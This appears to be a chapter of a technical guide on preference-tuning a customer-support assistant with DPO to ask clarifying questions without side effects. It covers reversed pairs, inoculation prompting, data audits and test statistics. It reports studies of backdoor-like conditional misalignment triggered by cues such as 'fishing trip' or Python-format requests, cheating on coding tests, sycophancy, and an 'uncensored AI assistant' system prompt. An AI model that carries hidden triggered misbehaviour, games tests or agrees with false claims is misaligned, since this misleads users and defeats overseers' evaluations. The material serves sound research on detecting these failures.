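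### Mixing in general preference data

An existing preference dataset can also serve as control data, which saves the developer from writing prompts for hundreds of other tasks. But these datasets can contain preferences that conflict with the target behaviour. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven of them in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, using an automated method explained below. In HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons released by Anthropic, annotators were 7 percentage points more likely to choose a response that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question, after adjusting for length. The two responses differed in this way in 24% of the pairs. Annotators were 14 points less likely to choose responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question.

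Mixing this dataset into the subscription pairs would therefore partly train the assistant to stop asking. Other datasets would cause other problems. In votes from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Preferences also conflict across datasets, with flippant jokes more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes in general data should first remove the pairs in which only one response asks the user a question, or at least count how often the response that asks wins.

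It is unclear how much mixing in unrelated data reduces leakage. Szablewski and colleagues trained some of their models with an equal amount of it and others without any, but leakage was too rare in all of them to show a difference.

### Pairs that reverse with the system prompt

If the developer wants to switch a behaviour on and off, the dataset can include the same two responses twice, under different system prompts and with the labels swapped. A model that ignored the system prompt would have margins of *m* and −*m* on the two copies and, by the calculation above, could not lower the loss at all.

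Gallego (2024), in *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, applied this to harmful requests. A model answered each request without restrictions, then criticised its answer and rewrote it to be safe. Gallego labelled the safe answer as chosen and the original as rejected when the system prompt asked for a harmless assistant, and swapped the labels when the prompt was "You are an uncensored AI assistant". For comparison, Gallego trained the same models with ordinary DPO, using only the harmless prompt. GPT-4 judged whether each new answer fitted its system prompt.

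| Model | Training | Fits the harmless prompt | Fits the uncensored prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 7B | None | 73% | 85% |
| | Ordinary DPO | 96% | 12% |
| | Reversed pairs | 100% | 100% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | None | 88% | 65% |
| | Ordinary DPO | 100% | 0% |
| | Reversed pairs | 100% | 96% |

The ordinary DPO data never included the uncensored prompt, yet the models almost completely stopped obeying it. Training on one-sided pairs therefore spread the behaviour to a context where the opposite was wanted. Reversing the labels prevented this without any new responses. The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages, which vary considerably between test runs. The untrained SOLAR model scored 65% on the uncensored prompt in the first experiment but 38% in the second.

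That second experiment added pairs for honest and role-played answers, and Gallego checked the resulting models on four general benchmarks. The average score rose from 66.2 to 68.6 for OpenHermes and from 74.2 to 74.3 for SOLAR. Nearly all of OpenHermes's gain came from TruthfulQA, possibly because of the added honesty pairs.

The method also works for degrees of a behaviour. In *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, Gallego (2025) had larger models write creative texts that aimed for a low, moderate or extremely high score on one of four style rubrics. One rubric rewarded unconventional and fragmented prose. A short summary of the rubric and level became the system prompt. Each pair of texts at different levels appeared twice, with the chosen and rejected texts swapped to match the system prompt. After one pass over 900 examples, a judge placed the trained models'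 texts at the requested level more often.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rocinante 12B | 55% | 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 60% | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 52% | 78% |
| Phi-4 14B | 68% | 77% |

Some of these models could already put the levels in the right order before training. For Phi-4, the rank correlation between requested level and score rose only from 0.92 to 0.93 with training, so training mainly corrected how far the model went at each level. This helps with the overshooting described earlier. But the test used the same rubrics and system prompts as the training data, so it does not show whether the models would follow a new rubric.

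A streaming company could use reversed pairs to train its assistant to ask customers before acting but to act on the most likely interpretation of a staff request. It would also need pairs with its ordinary system prompt, because the two instructions don't define what the assistant should do when neither is present. Anyone who can edit the system prompt can turn the behaviour off, so the method is a poor choice for safeguards such as locking a stolen account.

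### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes the chosen responses contain the unwanted trait, and rewriting them all would be impractical. In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the responses, adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the trait, and removes the instruction when training ends. Two groups introduced the method independently in October 2025, both using SFT.

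*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits from this data. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new prompts in English but still often used capitals. Inoculating against capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. When the training data included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions.

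*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested four other traits: cheating on coding tests, relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, agreeing with wrong answers, and toxicity. In the coding experiment, every solution in the training data cheated by returning only the output needed to pass a visible test. With two of the four inoculation instructions tested, Qwen 2 7B still wrote correct solutions more often after training than before.

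The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend testing candidate instructions on the untrained model and using the one that brings out the trait most strongly. In their experiments, how strongly an instruction brought out the trait correlated with how well it later protected the model, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, except in one base model that did not follow any of the instructions. Longer training may weaken the protection. Two of six models also became more likely to misbehave when asked to.

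The trait can also come back without a request. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction and then tested it under harmless system prompts. Some of these prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", produced misaligned answers that the original model did not give. In another experiment, they inoculated against a hidden Hitler persona, but the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back in up to 90% of responses in some training runs and in none in others. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* attributes such failures to putting the same instruction on every example, which leaves the model to infer where the trait should stop.

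There appears to be no published test with preference pairs. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a later comparison of defences, also trains on single responses. The mechanism that Tan and colleagues propose may not carry over to DPO. They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change. In SFT, the upward push on a token's logit is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. If the instruction raises *p* from 10% to 95%, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.05. In DPO, suppose the chosen and rejected responses first differ at one token. The difference between the two log-probabilities there is

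$$\log p_c-\log p_r=z_c-z_r$$

where *z<sub>c</sub>* and *z<sub>r</sub>* are the logits. The gradient is 1 for the chosen token and −1 for the rejected one, whatever their probabilities. The pair's weight also starts at 0.5 regardless, because the reference model sees the same instruction. At this token, then, the instruction would not reduce the initial pressure at all.

Inoculation could still work with DPO if the model learned to associate the trait with the instruction. But preference pairs allow a simpler fix that isn't available in SFT. If the chosen responses contain unwanted emojis, the developer can add emojis to the rejected responses too, which cancels most of the effect.

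### Training settings

Settings such as β, the number of steps and the size of the trained adapter limit how much the model changes, but do little to control which requests the change affects. For example, suppose the subscription assistant initially asks a question on 10% of ambiguous requests and 2% of near misses. Training raises the log-odds of asking by some amount on ambiguous requests and by a fixed fraction of that amount, the spillover, on near misses.

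| Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on near misses, spillover 0.6 | Asks on near misses, spillover 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3% |
| 75% | 13% | 4% |
| 90% | 22% | 5% |

Gentler training moves the model up a column, so it asks fewer needless questions but also fewer useful ones. Moving it to the right-hand column requires changing what the pairs distinguish. The numbers are invented, but two results are consistent with this pattern. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, changing the training settings reduced spread only by making the model learn less. Stephan and colleagues found that, for prompting, SFT and DPO without controls, instructions the model followed well also spread widely. With control prompts, the model could follow instructions better while spreading them much less.

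Beta has a clear meaning only at the theoretical optimum. There, if the rejected responses come from the reference model, a β of 1 reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. Stephan and colleagues show that a β of 2 gives the geometric mean of that distribution and the reference model's own, so a behaviour that appears in 10% of the reference model's answers and 90% of the chosen responses would end at 50%. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, so a developer can't rely on β to set the final rate. In the experiments on overused phrases, a higher β did less damage to the writing but removed fewer of the phrases.

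A penalty on divergence from the starting model is more selective if it applies only to control prompts, but it can still be too strict. When Stephan and colleagues replaced imitation of the original answers with a penalty that compared the two models' full probability distributions at every token, adherence fell substantially on prompts where the instruction applied. Imitation constrains only the tokens in the sampled answer, while the full penalty also constrains the probabilities of all the other tokens the model could have chosen. Because both kinds of prompt share the same weights, these extra constraints can also limit how much the model changes on prompts where the instruction applies.

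A developer who saves checkpoints during training can go back to an earlier one without retraining. The best checkpoint is usually not the one with the lowest loss. If the trained behaviour is asking clarifying questions, the developer can set a limit on needless questions, discard the checkpoints that exceed it, and keep the remaining one that asks most often when requests are ambiguous. This choice needs a validation set separate from the final test set, because the best score among many checkpoints is partly due to chance.

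Training only a small adapter does little to limit spread. Stephan and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter of rank 64, and plain DPO still had a spread of 0.517. Training all the weights can still make side effects worse, as it did for the Llama reward model in Puri and Prakash's politeness control. The stronger reason to use an adapter is that the developer can detach it. A company that uses one model for customer support and for legal notices can load the adapter only for support. Developers can also combine adapters. Stephan and colleagues tested ten combinations of two adapters, each trained on a separate instruction, and the model followed both instructions about as well as it had followed each alone.

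### Auditing the pairs before training

The classifier described earlier shows whether surface cues separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones. To identify those cues, the developer can calculate the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher on each feature, such as length, amount of bold text or positive sentiment. If there is no real difference, that share should fall between about 45% and 55% with 400 pairs. With 100 pairs the range widens to 40–60%, so checks on small groups of prompts will miss moderate differences. A separate check for sentiment is worthwhile because a cheerful sentence and a curt one can have the same length and punctuation.

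These checks find only what the developer thinks to measure. Movva and colleagues' method finds the features automatically:

1. A text-embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the program subtracts one response's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder breaks these differences into 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature.
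4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance of winning, with the length difference held constant.

The features recovered 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's advantage over guessing. Movva and colleagues also used them to repair the LMArena data. They found the pairs in which users had most clearly preferred unsafe answers to refusals, and swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of them. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and barely changed its other scores.

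The method has two limitations for a custom behaviour. Its embeddings cover only the responses, so the preference for questions cancels out in a perfectly mirrored dataset, and the developer should analyse trigger and control pairs separately. A few hundred pairs are also probably too few to train an autoencoder, so it is more practical to ask a language model to list the differences in each pair, as Huang and Goyal did.

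An audit can also look for one named trait inside the model. Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors, from 2025, obtains a direction for a trait such as sycophancy by running a model under opposing instructions and subtracting its average internal activity in one case from the other. They found that changes in a trait during fine-tuning went with movement along its direction, and used training data's projections onto it to predict such changes in advance. A natural version for preference pairs is

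$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h(x_i,y_{c,i})-h(x_i,y_{r,i})\bigr)\cdot v$$

where *v* is the direction, *h* is the model's average internal activity over a response, and *N* is the number of pairs. A clearly positive value suggests that the chosen responses favour the trait. The selection score from the previous section can serve the same purpose, with a description of the trait as its system prompt. Both require the developer to name the trait first.

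A suspicious result is easier to find than to fix. Swapping labels worked on LMArena because a recognisable kind of pair caused the problem, but OLMo 3's sycophancy, discussed in the previous section, had no such recognisable source. The audit should also cover the whole training mixture, because Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean, contrasting data can strengthen a hidden effect that the suspect examples barely produce on their own.

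### A test plan for the subscription assistant

Every test should also be run on the starting model, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether training caused a side effect or the model already behaved that way. A second useful baseline is the starting model with a written instruction to ask about ambiguous requests. In Stephan and colleagues' experiments, the plain instruction produced the highest adherence of any method, so training is only worthwhile if it spreads the behaviour less to requests where it isn't wanted.

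| Test | Prompts | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 300 ambiguous requests from seed groups absent from training | Replies with one useful question and no action |
| Controls | 300 ordinary requests, including some unrelated to subscriptions | Needless questions |
| Near misses | 300 requests with one active plan, a misspelt plan name or a plan named earlier | Needless questions |
| Long conversations | 100 conversations of 20 customer messages | Questions the customer has already answered, and guesses late in the conversation |
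| General abilities | Benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics and knowledge | Each score separately |
| Honesty | Customers who state something false or dispute a correct answer | Agreement with the false claim |
| Safety | Harmful requests, harmless ones that sound similar, and open-ended questions about values | Harmful answers, needless refusals and misaligned statements |

Long conversations should be tested separately because even a low error rate per reply adds up. If the assistant asks a needless question in 1% of its replies, and these errors are independent, about 18% of 20-reply conversations will contain at least one. The test conversations should include cases where the customer answers a question and later makes a new ambiguous request. An assistant trained only on single messages might assume the earlier answer also applies to the new request.

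The honesty test should include upset customers as well as calm ones, because models in the warmth experiments described earlier made more errors when users expressed sadness. For a persona or a tone of voice, the developer could add the trait test that Maiya and colleagues used, which can reveal changes nobody thought to list.

### What the counts can show

Suppose the assistant asks no needless questions on the 300 control prompts. If the true rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives

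$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

so a true rate of about 1% is still plausible at 95% confidence. For an assistant that handles 50,000 clear requests a day, that would mean 500 needless questions. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a single leak.

Similar prompts provide less information than their number suggests. If the 300 prompts are 30 variants of each of 10 seed questions, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction divides the sample size by

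$$1+(30-1)\times 0.2=6.8$$

The test then gives about as much information as 44 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises to roughly 7%. Writing more seed questions helps more than writing more variants.

If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies, it will flag about three in a set of 300 that contains no leaks, so a person should read every flagged reply. Missed leaks are harder to notice. If the judge detects only 80% of leaks, the 1% limit on the leak rate becomes about 1.25%.

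To compare two models, the developer should run both on the same prompts and look at the ones where they differ. Say the trained assistant asks a needless question on 12 near misses that the starting model answered, and answers two on which the starting model asked. The rate has risen by 10 in 300, or 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{12+2-(12-2)^2/300}}{300}\approx 1.2\text{ points}$$

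The increase is 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But with twenty independent measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one will cross the usual 5% threshold by luck. A surprising result on one benchmark is best checked with fresh prompts or a second training run.

### When a model passes its tests and misbehaves elsewhere

Control data and control tests often come from the same source, in which case a good score may show only that the model has learned where the boundary lies. Dubiński and colleagues demonstrated this by using SFT to train GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions for detecting misalignment. When they changed "a road trip" to "a fishing trip" in the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were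 misaligned.

The format requested for an answer can trigger a trained behaviour, just as subject matter can. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for each answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%. Further training on benign data did not fully remove the effect. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign chat examples still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, ten times as often as without it.

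The account record could become such a cue if every subscription pair begins with one and no general pair does, because it would then mark the context in which the model learned its new behaviour. Mirrored control pairs also contain the record, so they keep the model from learning to ask whenever it sees one. But they don't prevent side effects that no pair covers, such as agreeing with false claims. These might appear only when an account record is present, so standard honesty and safety benchmarks, which never include one, could miss them.

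The developer should therefore run the honesty and safety tests twice, once as published and once with the company's system prompt and an account record placed before each question. It is unknown whether benign preference pairs cause hidden side effects like those from insecure code, but the second run takes little extra work because it uses the same questions. The developer should also read the results for each question separately, because an average can hide failures. In the model given 10,000 benign examples, the misaligned answers came mainly from two of the eight questions, and an average over a larger test set could easily have hidden them.
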